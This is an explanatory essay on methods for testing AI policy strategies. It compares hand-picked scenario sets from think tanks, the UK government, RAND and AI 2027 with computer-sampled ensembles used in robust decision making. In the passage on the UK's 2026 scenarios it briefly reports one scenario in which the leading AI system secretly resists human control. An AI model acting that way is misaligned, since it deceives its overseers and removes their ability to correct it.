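# Computer-generated scenario ensembles and scenario discovery versus hand-picked AI futures

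## Why the choice of futures matters when a strategy is tested

Scenario analysis is a way to judge a plan when nobody can forecast the conditions it will face. The analyst describes several ways the world could turn out, works out how the plan would do in each, and compares it with the alternatives. Military planners began using this method in the 1950s and oil companies around 1970. People now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI).

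A *strategy* is a plan of action that someone could adopt, such as a government's decision to license large AI models. A *future* is one complete set of assumptions about how the world turns out, apart from the strategy itself. It can be a story or a list of numbers used as inputs to a model. A *scenario* is a future, or a group of similar futures, that the analyst singles out when testing strategies. The result of a test therefore depends on which futures the analyst chooses, and the same strategy can look safe or reckless depending on that choice.

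### Deep uncertainty

Much ordinary planning deals with risks whose probabilities people can agree on. An insurer does not know which houses will burn this year, but can use long records to estimate how many will. Under deep uncertainty, that kind of agreement is missing. *Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017), a talk by a researcher at the US policy institute RAND, describes it as a condition in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely the alternative futures are or how actions lead to consequences. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) had earlier listed three things that may be in dispute: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the model's uncertain inputs, and the value of the outcomes. People who share every factual belief can still disagree about the value of outcomes, for instance when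 one cares most about faster medical progress and another about a small chance of catastrophe.

AI timelines, meaning estimates of the number of years until AI reaches a stated level of ability, are a good example. They depend heavily on the level chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gathers the main estimates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that outperform humans at every task, by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the median was 2060. For the full automation of labour, the median in the 2023 survey was 2116. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), under criteria looser than many definitions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.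 Some forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years.

These dates answer different questions, and the survey is older than the other figures, so the spread somewhat overstates the real disagreement. But these differences don't account for all of it. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

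Opinions on alignment difficulty, meaning how much work it takes to make a highly capable AI system reliably act as intended, range from easy to impossible. Some informed people expect present methods to keep working with steady improvement. Others think no amount of work could give assurance about a system much more capable than its makers. Difficulty also has no common unit. Two forecasters who disagree about a date still agree on what a year is, but "hard" could mean another decade of research, a hundred times the money, or a proof that nobody will ever find. Discussion does not reliably resolve such disagreements. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which subject experts and forecasters with strong track records still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured deliberation.

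Such disagreements also affect policy. Players in a series of 2024 war games recommended very different measures depending on how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to spend less effort on exact probabilities and to prepare for a range of AI futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding, which means someone has to choose those futures.

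### Regret, and what one more future can do

Without agreed probabilities, analysts can't calculate which strategy does best on average. A common alternative is to compare strategies by regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available strategy would have done. The minimax regret rule needs no probabilities and picks the strategy whose largest regret, over all the futures considered, is smallest.

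Suppose a government can *act early*, paying now for safety research and imposing strict rules on AI developers, or *wait* for more evidence. The scores in the table are invented and range from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

| Future | Score if it acts early | Score if it waits | Regret of acting early | Regret of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced AI comes soon, alignment is hard | 70 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
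| 2. Advanced AI comes late, alignment is easy | 60 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 3. Advanced AI comes late, by a technical route that makes the early rules and research useless | 30 | 75 | 45 | 0 |
| **Largest regret, futures 1 and 2 only** | | | **20** | **30** |
| **Largest regret, all three futures** | | | **45** | **30** |

With only the first two futures, the government should act early, because its largest possible regret is 20 points, compared with 30 for waiting. Adding the third future raises the largest regret of acting early to 45, so the government should wait, even though no score has changed. Two planners acting in good faith may disagree about whether future 3 is too far-fetched to include, and they will then recommend opposite strategies.

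Other decision rules have the same problem. A government that looks only at the worst score in each column would also act early with two futures (60 against 40) and wait with three (30 against 40). So would one that averages the scores, weighting every future equally (65 against 60 with two futures, about 53 against 65 with three). The rules differ in that minimax regret depends on how extreme the futures are, while an average depends on how many there are of each kind. Adding a second copy of future 2 to the first two futures does not affect minimax regret, because only the largest regret counts, but it reverses the ranking by average, to roughly 63 for acting early and 67 for waiting.

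A drawback of testing a strategy without probabilities is that every future on the list gets full weight, however unlikely it is. The analyst still judges likelihood when deciding which futures to list.

The recommendation also depends on which strategies are compared. If a crash programme were added that scored 95 in future 1 and zero in the other two futures, its largest regret would be 80, so the rule would never select it. But adding it would raise the regret of waiting in future 1 from 30 to 55, while the largest regret of acting early would stay at 45. The recommendation over all three futures would therefore switch back to acting early.

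### Futures that people write

In the older method, people use their judgement to choose and write a small number of futures, called a hand-picked scenario set. Most AI scenarios published in recent years are hand-picked. *Scenario planning*, from SRI, a research institute that helped to formalise the technique, follows the usual account and traces its origins to Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at RAND who wrote about how a nuclear war might start and unfold. Kahn became known to the public with *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. By the time his *Thinking About the Unthinkable* came out in 1962, he had left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*.

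In *Political-Military Scenarios*, DeWeerd (1967) recalled hearing a general ask for the "scenario" of a recent military event in the summer of 1944. He thought it was a joke, since he knew the term only from film and radio scripts. His paper, written at RAND, is mostly practical advice on setting up war games, but it also warns about how scenarios are selected. DeWeerd lists the purposes for which people write scenarios and calls one of them, making a particular weapon or strategy look good, "far more dangerous and objectionable" than the rest.

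People who choose scenarios honestly can choose badly too. DeWeerd cites the memoirs of General Matthew Ridgway, who in 1940 wrote a war game that opened with a surprise Japanese air attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor. His fellow officers objected that such an attack was too improbable to be a proper basis for a manoeuvre, but it happened the following year.

Scenario planning entered business largely through the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. *Ghost in a Shell*, a history based on the company's scenario archives, traces the start to 1967, when the Shell planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland took part in an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes an early trial at Shell's French company. The planners built four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would liberalise its oil market.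 He thought the scenarios were nearly useless for decisions because combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting advice.

Later sets were more deliberate. In September 1972 Wack's team showed Shell's top management six scenarios in two families. The first family assumed a disruption of oil supply around 1975, and its three scenarios differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody dealt with it. The second assumed that enough energy would somehow be available, and the team built it largely to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect business as usual. One of its scenarios needed what the planners called three miracles: large oil finds in every province at once, producing countries happy to drain their reserves at consumers' will, and no crisis that called for spare capacity. In 1973 the team added two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed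 the disruption by 5 and 15 years and which it regarded as illusions. It used them to measure the "regret" Shell would feel if it prepared for a shock that did not come. This measure is close to the regret in the table, calculated for two futures that the planners picked for the purpose.

Wack was open about choosing scenarios to change how decision makers saw the world. He always included a surprise-free scenario because managers were likely to reject the whole exercise if they recognised nothing of their own outlook in it, though in his experience such scenarios rarely come true. The method became famous when oil prices shot up after the embargo of autumn 1973, but by his own account no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had really been acting on the 1972 scenarios.

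*Ghost in a Shell* (2021) gives a less flattering explanation of the same work. It argues that Shell used scenarios strategically, to counter the claim that oil was a limited resource. Both OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, and the Club of Rome, the group behind the 1972 report *Limits to Growth*, were making that claim at the time. The two accounts disagree about motive, but in both the planners picked futures partly for their effect on an audience.

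Scenario planning did not develop a standard procedure that would lead two competent teams to the same set of futures. In *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) repeat another writer's description of the field as "methodological chaos" and think the chaos is unlikely to disappear soon.

### Futures that a computer samples

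Writing futures by hand also becomes impractical as the number of uncertainties grows. Two uncertainties with two possible values each give four combinations, as in the French trial, and Wack found that describing even those four in the detail of a normal Shell plan would almost quadruple the planners' workload. Ten uncertainties with three values each give 59,049 combinations, which is too many for people to write as stories, though a computer can run a simple model that many times.

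Steven Bankes, another RAND researcher, provided the rationale for doing so. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), he distinguishes two uses of a model. Engineers can check a digital wind tunnel against experiments and then rely on its predictions. Nobody can check a model of a third world war this way because, as he remarks, the war can't be staged several times. Analysts nevertheless tended to treat such models as predictive, building one very large program, filling it with best estimates and running a few cases.

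Bankes proposed treating each model run as an experiment that shows what follows if its assumptions are true. The analyst makes many runs, preferably with several different models, and looks for conclusions that hold across all of them. The product is an argument for or against a policy, and the model's output is at most one step in that argument. He called this exploratory modelling, and the idea reached a wider readership through his 1993 paper *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* in *Operations Research*.

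Lempert and colleagues argue that any small number of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong. They say analysts should consider hundreds to millions of computed cases, in the hope that one will be close enough to what actually happens. Such a collection is called an ensemble, and it is made by running a model with many combinations of input values. For AI, the inputs might include the year in which AI reaches some stated level and a number representing alignment difficulty. The analyst sets a parameter range for each input, which is the lowest and highest value the computer may sample, and the computer draws the combinations. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts use an ensemble to find the futures in which a strategy fails, then revise the strategy. In scenario discovery, an algorithm such as the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) describes those failures in simple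 terms.

### Analyst discretion

Part of the appeal of computer-generated scenarios is their impartiality. Lempert and colleagues observe that people are good at neglecting inconvenient facts, while computers can "search without prejudice for counterexamples to cherished hypotheses". A computer that samples a whole range will not leave out the Pearl Harbor case because people find it silly.

The issue here is analyst discretion, which is the room an analyst has to change the verdict through choices that others could reasonably have made differently. Rigging a scenario to make a weapon look good is an abuse of discretion, but Ridgway's fellow officers were exercising it too, and so is the planner who leaves future 3 out of the table. Discretion doesn't include choices that make no difference to the verdict, such as the name of a scenario, or arithmetic mistakes, which no one could reasonably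 defend.

Bankes still expected analysts to use judgement in deciding which uncertainties to explore first, since no one can run every plausible model. He also warned that modellers tend to represent in detail whatever they know how to model and ignore the rest, and that at worst a model gives self-serving views a "scientific costume". In the example above, future 3 will appear in an ensemble only if someone has built a model in which AI can arrive by a different technical route. If the range for the arrival date stops at 2035, the ensemble may contain no late futures, however many cases the computer runs.

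Does sampling futures by computer leave an analyst less room to influence the verdict on a strategy than writing a few futures by hand, given that a person still builds the model and sets the ranges?

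## Hand-picked AI futures and how they are selected

People who write AI scenarios today often follow a set procedure. Some of them publish it, so outsiders can see which steps might have led another team to different futures. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published one of the most detailed accounts. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the centre's five scenarios, written for policymakers who must decide now without knowing whether AI progress will stall or accelerate.

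### From 25 parameters to five scenarios

The work ran from August 2024 to April 2025. According to the Centre for Future Generations' published methodology, staff first listed 25 parameters, which are features of the world that could change a major decision, such as where to put billions in AI investment. They kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another as causes. For instance, they dropped a global recession because it would act mainly by reducing the money for AI development, and job losses because these would depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

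The team treated each of the nine as a yes-or-no question.

| Parameter | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI systems reliably carry out well-defined office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research and development (R&D) | AI agents can make the whole process of AI R&D at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills more than a million people |
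| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI systems share their developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10^27 computing operations |
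| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to beat the other to a decisive advantage in AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models |

Nine questions with two answers each give 2^9, or 512, combinations. The team reduced these to a readable set using morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many parts that are hard to quantify. The analyst lists the parameters and the values each can take, and treats every combination as a candidate. Because there are too many candidates to examine closely, the analyst judges whether small groups of values, usually pairs, could occur together. Nine yes-or-no parameters form 36 pairs with four combinations each, which makes 144 pairings to judge. Rejecting a single pairing removes the 128 candidates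 that contain it.

The team rejected combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and it lists four kinds:

- Neither automated AI R&D nor scalable alignment exists. The team thought AI would be less capable without automated R&D, so alignment would matter less.
- There is a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, but no multilateral agreement. The team thought that the first two could not both be true without such an agreement.
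- Powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale.
- The US and China are in an AI arms race without automated AI R&D.

Together these rules remove 302 combinations and leave 210. Staff then asked which broad situations the set had to include. One was a contest between the US and China in which AI R&D is automated, the US is barely ahead and no treaty exists. They considered whether adding open-weight models or scalable alignment would change that story enough to matter for decisions. If a variation would not, they merged it into another scenario. This produced ten draft narratives, about as many as they thought readers could handle.

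Twenty experts commented on the drafts, and some of their comments led to changes in the scenarios. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but reviewers thought a long, tense stand-off was also possible, so that scenario now has two endings. The final five, each with two endings, are *Plateau*, in which progress slows; *Big AI*, in which a few companies dominate; *Arms Race*; *Diplomacy*, in which a serious incident or credible evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate; and *Takeoff*, in which AI systems automate their own improvement. *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' online version, introduces the five with only two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. Wack's trial at Shell's French company also used two variables, though the centre's team considered far more before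 settling on its two.

### Where judgement entered

The third rule is the clearest example of analyst discretion. The Centre for Future Generations excluded this combination because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a set small enough to use. It does not claim that such a future is improbable. Seventy of the 302 rejected combinations break only this rule. The published code also contradicts the rule's wording, because it rejects combinations in which the guardrails fail, which are the ones the team says it wanted to keep.

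If a government were considering a ban on releasing the weights of powerful models, this rule would make the ban look good wherever it had any effect, because people misuse powerful open models on a large scale in every remaining combination where they exist. The ban would do the most damage in futures where open models are cheap, useful and mostly harmless, and the rule has removed those. The finished stories are somewhat less one-sided. In one ending of *Plateau*, open-source alternatives keep prices low, and large organisations cope with a rise in cybercrime. But AI progress has stalled in that story, and the models that companies give away are older or smaller.

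The rule about arms races looks more like a factual judgement, yet informed people could easily disagree with it. The team reasoned that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains from automated R&D. But governments can race towards something that does not exist yet. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about such a race, in which states compete because they expect the first to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage.

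Read literally, even the rule about front-runners wrongly excludes futures in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone. The rule makes sense when the front-runner is American, because the US lead over China then can't be under a year. But if the front-runner is Chinese, the leading American developer is behind, and so is also "less than 1 year ahead".

The set also contains little information about timelines, because none of the nine parameters is a date. The team decided when things happen while writing the stories year by year, so the 512 combinations don't distinguish automated AI R&D in 2028 from automated AI R&D in 2038. Alignment difficulty is included only as whether a method is known, regardless of how much work it took to find.

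Once the stories were written, the team estimated how fast the largest training runs would grow in each. The starting rates were 2.5 times a year in *Plateau*, 3 in *Big AI*, 3.25 in *Diplomacy* and *Arms Race*, and 3.5 in *Takeoff*, with growth slowing over time. The team chose these rates to match the narratives, so they illustrate the scenarios but are not independent evidence for them. An ensemble reverses this order, with the analyst choosing the inputs and the model producing the outcome. The team considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided not to.

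### Testing policies against the five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations later used the scenarios to choose policies for Europe. For its report *AI Preparedness*, seven staff members independently rated a long list of more than forty options. They scored each option's urgency, political tractability and difficulty of implementation from 1 to 3. To assess robustness, they noted the scenarios in which the option would be particularly valuable and any in which it could backfire. They also recorded how confident they were in recommending it and voted for their ten favourites. The centre kept twenty options, which it says perform well across all five scenarios.

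Options that "perform well" can still vary in value between scenarios. The centre considers new research agencies with more freedom to take risks critical in *Arms Race* but less so in *Plateau*. Investment to make European industry an essential partner for AI companies is most valuable in *Big AI* and less relevant in *Takeoff*, where rapid automation may bypass industrial partnerships. If three or more evaluators saw significant downside risks in particular scenarios, the centre flagged the option as potentially controversial but could still keep it on the list.

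A test like this is still useful because it can expose a plan that makes sense only if one forecast is right, and because it makes evaluators give reasons that others can check. For example, the centre rates reform of national tax systems as critical in *Takeoff* because mass automation could destroy much of the income from labour that governments now tax. Someone who thinks governments could easily tax companies instead can dispute that reason directly. The exercise also takes little enough work that a small team can repeat it when circumstances change.

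But without a model of outcomes, the evaluators couldn't say how much an option helps. A measure that prevents 1 per cent of the damage in every scenario and one that prevents half of it could both count as robust. They also couldn't calculate regret without numerical scores. And they had no failure threshold, the outcome level below which a strategy counts as a failure, so they couldn't find the point at which a policy stops working. They could say that an option matters less in *Plateau*, but not how slow progress would have to be before the option was no longer worth the money.

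The centre acknowledges that it relied on expert judgement instead of quantitative modelling, that its scores are only indicative, and that its method ignores how options affect one another. The last limitation is serious because the centre also tells readers not to pick and choose among the twenty options, arguing that they work as a system and that missing parts undermine the whole. The staff rated the options one by one, so the ratings cannot support that claim.

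The centre also used the scenarios both to find policy options and to test them. If someone suggests a policy because it would help in *Arms Race*, it will probably get a good rating there. A stricter test would include futures that nobody had in mind when drawing up the list of options.

The choice of scenarios may not have affected the result much. Many of the twenty options build general capacity, such as investment capital, technical expertise in government and computing infrastructure, which would be useful in almost any scenario. For the same reason, passing the test is weak evidence for an option. The choice of scenarios would matter much more for a policy with large downsides in some futures, like the ban on open-weight models.

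### Scenarios from the UK government, RAND and AI 2027

UK officials used a similar procedure for the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which they prepared in a hurry in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. With input from more than 70 experts, they grouped 27 uncertainties into five and gave each two extreme outcomes, a step they describe as "unrealistically binary" but necessary. This produced 32 combinations. They used morphological analysis to cut these to 13, and experts then voted to help choose the final five.

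The office deliberately left out largely benign futures. The scenarios assume no new action by the UK government, so that officials can use them to test policies, and most of the experts thought a good outcome would require such action. The reasoning is sensible, but if officials test policies only against troubled futures, they will easily see the benefits of intervening and may miss the downsides of intervening where it wasn't needed.

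The office scored its scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high), which makes it possible to see which combinations are missing.

| Scenario | Capability | Open access | Safety | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

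In all five futures, safety is poor if access is open and good if a few companies control it. Officials who use only these futures therefore cannot distinguish the effects of open access from those of poor safety, even though open models may well be harder to make safe. The Centre for Future Generations left out nearly the same future but gave a different reason.

The Government Office for Science published a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. It used what it calls the same methodology but separated the effect of AI on jobs from the level of AI use, which made six uncertainties. It also added a more favourable scenario, *Augmented Growth*, to balance risks and opportunities better. The office had ruled out this kind of future in 2023. AI had changed a great deal by 2026, but the wish for more balance was a judgement about what the set was for.

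The 2026 set drops other futures from the 2023 set, including one in which people make little use of very capable AI. The office still considers this one possible, particularly if access is limited or legal and cultural barriers remain high. Only one of the five new scenarios has AI progress taking off, and in that scenario the leading system secretly resists human control. If a plan fails there, officials can't easily tell whether very rapid progress or misalignment caused the failure. Six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale, allow 15,625 combinations, so any set of five scenarios will leave such gaps.

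Users of a scenario set can narrow it further. When the UK health department adapted the new scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and kept three of the five, dropping both in which progress slows. It reasoned that the important question for health care is how the country uses advanced AI, not whether advanced AI will exist. That may be right, but it means that a plan that depends on rapid progress will not be tested against a slowdown.

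RAND researchers developed robust decision making, but most of their published work on AGI has relied on stories and games. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. The futures combine two ways of developing AGI, centralised and decentralised, with four outcomes: the US gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or development stops. The researchers wrote a story for every combination, so their main choices were the two variables and the starting assumption that AGI is possible and will transform the world, which rules out a plateau.

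The eight futures are also hard to use for testing strategies, because each one already includes the geopolitical outcome. A US strategy can't be said to succeed or fail in a future that assumes the US has lost power. Pavel and colleagues wanted instead to broaden policymakers' thinking. They chose futures, including unlikely ones, for their impact and tested them in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They link this interest in extreme cases to RAND's work on deep uncertainty and cite RAND's page on robust decision making, but their methods section describes no computed ensemble.

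Each of RAND's games explores one future in depth. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants on a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Participants' advice depended on their judgements about a few issues, such as whether AI merely adds to biological threats or changes them fundamentally. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, reported that advice in an earlier game depended similarly on beliefs about lead time. People given the same scenario can therefore disagree about what to do because they fill in the details differently.

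Some of RAND's AGI work is mathematical. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of formal games and works out the most likely moves and payoffs. But this is different from running one model under thousands of assumptions. Stories and games are probably preferred partly because nobody has a widely accepted simulation of how AGI would affect world politics.

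*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known AI scenario of that year. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues tell one detailed story of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, which branches late on into only two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They support the story with quantitative forecasts, but both endings follow from the same rapid progress, so readers who want to consider a plateau or a much later arrival of superhuman AI must imagine those futures themselves.

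These projects also influenced one another. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, advised the Centre for Future Generations. The centre's staff also used the *AI 2027* estimates of future computing power as an upper limit for their own. At least two of the centre's other advisers later helped the UK government with its 2026 update. Consulting the same experts is reasonable in a small field, but it means that similar takeoff scenarios in several sets are not several independent judgements that such a future deserves attention.

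### The case for hand-picking, and the case against

The main advantage of a written scenario is causal detail. In one ending of *Plateau*, an AI company releases an open-weight model with new safeguards and holds back the software that turns it into a reliable agent. Volunteers soon build their own version of that software. Months later, a research group removes the safeguards without making the model less capable, and criminals use it to attack small companies and local governments that ignored the warnings. A policymaker can see several chances to intervene, for instance by helping small companies improve their security before the safeguards fail. Those chances would be much harder to see if a scenario model produced only a high score for misuse.

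Every detail added to a scenario makes the complete story less likely, since all of its parts have to come true. Defenders can reply that a scenario can be useful even if the whole story doesn't happen. For example, the weak security of small companies is worth fixing even if some other event exposes it.

Stories are also easy to discuss. Officials from thirteen UK government bodies took part in the workshops for the 2026 set, and the Government Office for Science wants departments to use it as a shared baseline. The health department took its versions to clinicians, regulators and academics and revised them after interviews. Few of these people would have had the time or training to criticise a simulation. Discussion brings out disagreements about causes that a group might otherwise never notice, though it doesn't guarantee agreement, as RAND's games showed. A shared baseline may also lead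 every department to overlook the same future.

Another argument for hand-picked scenarios is that they avoid false precision. Neither the Centre for Future Generations nor the UK office gives probabilities, and the experts disagree so much that any figures would have looked more reliable than they were. Critics can answer that readers will judge how likely each scenario is anyway, perhaps by treating all five as equally likely or settling on the one in the middle. Leaving out the numbers makes these judgments harder to see and challenge.

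Critics also worry that people may think a detailed and dramatic story is likely because it is easy to imagine. This worry is older than AI. Psychologists have tested how scenarios affect people's judgement, and some scenario writers, such as Wack at Shell, have knowingly accepted the risk. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A vivid story can correct that mistake, but it can also make an improbable future seem likely, and its author has no good way of knowing which effect it will have on a particular reader.

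A related danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or story one hears. After reading *AI 2027*, someone may treat 2027 as the default and think of other dates as early or late. Publishing several scenarios with different endings and updating them both help, but they help less when scenario writers begin each new set by reading the earlier ones.

The most basic objection is that there are too few futures. Five scenarios can't cover 512 combinations, let alone 15,625, and the missing ones may be those in which a policy fails. Defenders reply that variety matters more than number. A planner may learn less from ten thousand runs of a model with only one route to advanced AI than from two well-chosen stories with different routes. This reply is good when the writers have found the differences that matter, but weaker for the 2023 UK set, in which open access always came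 with poor safety. If a computer draws access and safety independently as separate model inputs, it will produce futures with open, safe AI even if nobody on the team finds them interesting.

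## Ensembles of computed futures in robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM) grew out of problems for which nobody trusted a forecast. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper recall that in the early 1990s Lempert was working on climate change at RAND, while Popper was working on how eastern Europe's communist societies were moving to market economies. Their colleague Steven Bankes wanted to know how imperfect computer models could help planners prepare for the next war instead of the last one. RDM combines Bankes's exploratory modelling with a routine for improving strategies.

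### The steps of an analysis

1. Frame the decision by listing the uncertainties, the options, the relations that connect them to outcomes, and the measures for judging those outcomes.
2. Choose a parameter range for each uncertain input.
3. Sample the ranges to make an ensemble of futures.
4. Run the model for every strategy in every future.
5. Work out each strategy's regret in each future, or compare its outcome with a failure threshold.
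6. Find the weak spots, which are the kinds of future in which a promising strategy does badly.
7. Revise the strategies, or the model if something important is missing, and run the test again.

Analysts first fill in a table called XLRM, after the letters for its four parts. Lempert and colleagues used it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, their 2003 study of economic growth and the environment.

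| Part | What goes in it | Examples from the 2003 study |
|---|---|---|
| X, exogenous uncertainties | Facts that the decision makers can't control | Economic growth, birth rates, how much pollution nature can absorb |
| L, policy levers | Actions they could take now | Policies that make production cleaner, near-term targets |
| R, relationships | How the uncertainties and actions produce outcomes | The equations of a simulation model |
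| M, measures | How people judge the outcomes | Income, life expectancy, state of the environment |

One choice of X and R makes a future, and one choice of L makes a strategy. The table also helps people see what they disagree about. Two officials who argue over a pollution tax may disagree about how firms would respond, which belongs under R or X, or about how much a forest is worth, which belongs under M. The analyst can run the model more times to see whether the first disagreement affects the choice of strategy. Model runs can't settle the second, which is about values, so the analyst repeats the comparison with each set of measures.

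In the fifth step, the regret of strategy *s* in future *f* is

regret(*s*, *f*) = best performance of any strategy in *f* − performance of *s* in *f*.

Some analysts divide a strategy's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best strategy, by the best strategy's performance, because falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. A strategy is robust if its regret stays small over a wide range of plausible futures and on the different measures the parties care about.

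The loop has no natural end. Lempert and colleagues accept that analysts will often stop because they have run out of time, money or ideas.

### Latin hypercube sampling

The obvious way to sample several ranges is a full grid, where the analyst picks a few values of each input and runs every combination. Ten inputs with five values each require 5^10, or 9,765,625, runs per strategy. At one second per run, each strategy would take 113 days, and the grid would still test only five values of each input.

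A Latin hypercube needs far fewer runs. The analyst chooses how many futures to draw, and the computer divides each input's range into that many equal slices. It draws one value from each slice and matches the values of different inputs at random, so that each slice appears in exactly one future. Suppose output per person grows by 0 to 5 per cent a year and pollution per unit of output falls by 0 to 5 per cent a year. Five futures might look like this.

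| Future | Growth in output per person (% a year) | Fall in pollution per unit of output (% a year) | Does pollution per person rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 3.7 | No |
| B | 1.6 | 1.2 | Yes |
| C | 2.9 | 4.5 | No |
| D | 3.3 | 0.8 | Yes |
| E | 4.7 | 2.1 | Yes |

Each column of percentages has one value between 0 and 1, one between 1 and 2, and so on. A full grid would take 25 runs here. With ten inputs it would take almost ten million, while five futures would still include a value from every slice of each range.

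Five futures are too few to show how ten inputs interact, so analysts usually draw thousands. At one second each, 5,000 runs take less than an hour and a half and cover 5,000 different values of every input. But a Latin hypercube guarantees only that each input is covered evenly on its own. If a strategy fails only when three particular inputs are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, a sample of 5,000 will contain about five failures. If the failure requires five such inputs, the sample will probably contain none. Lempert and colleagues therefore also used directed searches, in which the computer starts from a random future and keeps changing the inputs to increase a strategy's regret.

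### A founding study: growth and the environment to 2100

The 2003 study examined what people should do now to have both a strong economy and a healthy environment throughout the twenty-first century. The team adapted Wonderland, a small simulation by Herbert and Leeves (1998), and divided its world into a developed North and a developing South. Yearly pollution in each region is population times output per person times pollution per unit of output. When pollution exceeds a sustainable level, the environment's capacity to support people and production falls, slowly at first and then fast. The decline can slow growth and raise death rates. Nobody in the model knows the sustainable level in advance, so each region keeps today's policy until its leaders notice damage. They then choose again with full information.

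The adapted model has 43 uncertain inputs but is very crude. For the team's purpose, a wide range of futures mattered more than detail. The team had considered International Futures, a much more detailed model that covers 162 countries, but its equations assume that markets keep working. The team therefore could not use it to produce a future in which institutions break down, or to test whether a policy would prevent such a breakdown.

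Lempert and colleagues scored outcomes on four measures. Two combine income and life expectancy, one for the North and one for the whole world, and the other two add the state of the environment. Each score is an average yearly rate of improvement. On the worldwide measure without the environment, the twentieth century scores 2.1 per cent. The team suggests that a regret of one percentage point is like trading the twentieth century for a hundred years like the 1930s and 1940s.

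The first 16 strategies were fixed policies that speed up *decoupling*, the yearly fall in pollution per unit of output, by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each region. The team mapped how one of them, Slight Speed-Up, which adds one point in both regions, performed across 121 futures with different rates of economic growth and decoupling. Its regret was mild or nil in almost all of them on the measure that combines income and life expectancy in the North. On the worldwide measure that includes the environment, its regret was overwhelming in futures where the economy grew faster than decoupling reduced pollution per unit of output.

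The team then tested the same strategy in three hand-picked futures, modelled on those of a scenario-writing team called the Global Scenarios Group. In *Conventional Worlds*, well-regulated markets cope with environmental problems. In *Barbarization*, institutions fail to manage them, and in *Great Transition*, people's values change and the pressure on the environment eases. Slight Speed-Up had little or no regret on all four measures in all three futures, and a planner who looked only at these futures could have called it robust. It even turned *Barbarization* into something close to *Conventional Worlds*. But *Barbarization* lay close to the region of overwhelming regret on the map, so the strategy could have had overwhelming regret in a slightly different version of the same story.

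This result is good evidence that three futures can mislead, though the scenario writers could fairly object that Wonderland included only simplified versions of their much richer stories. A careful reader of the originals might have noticed dangers that the model leaves out.

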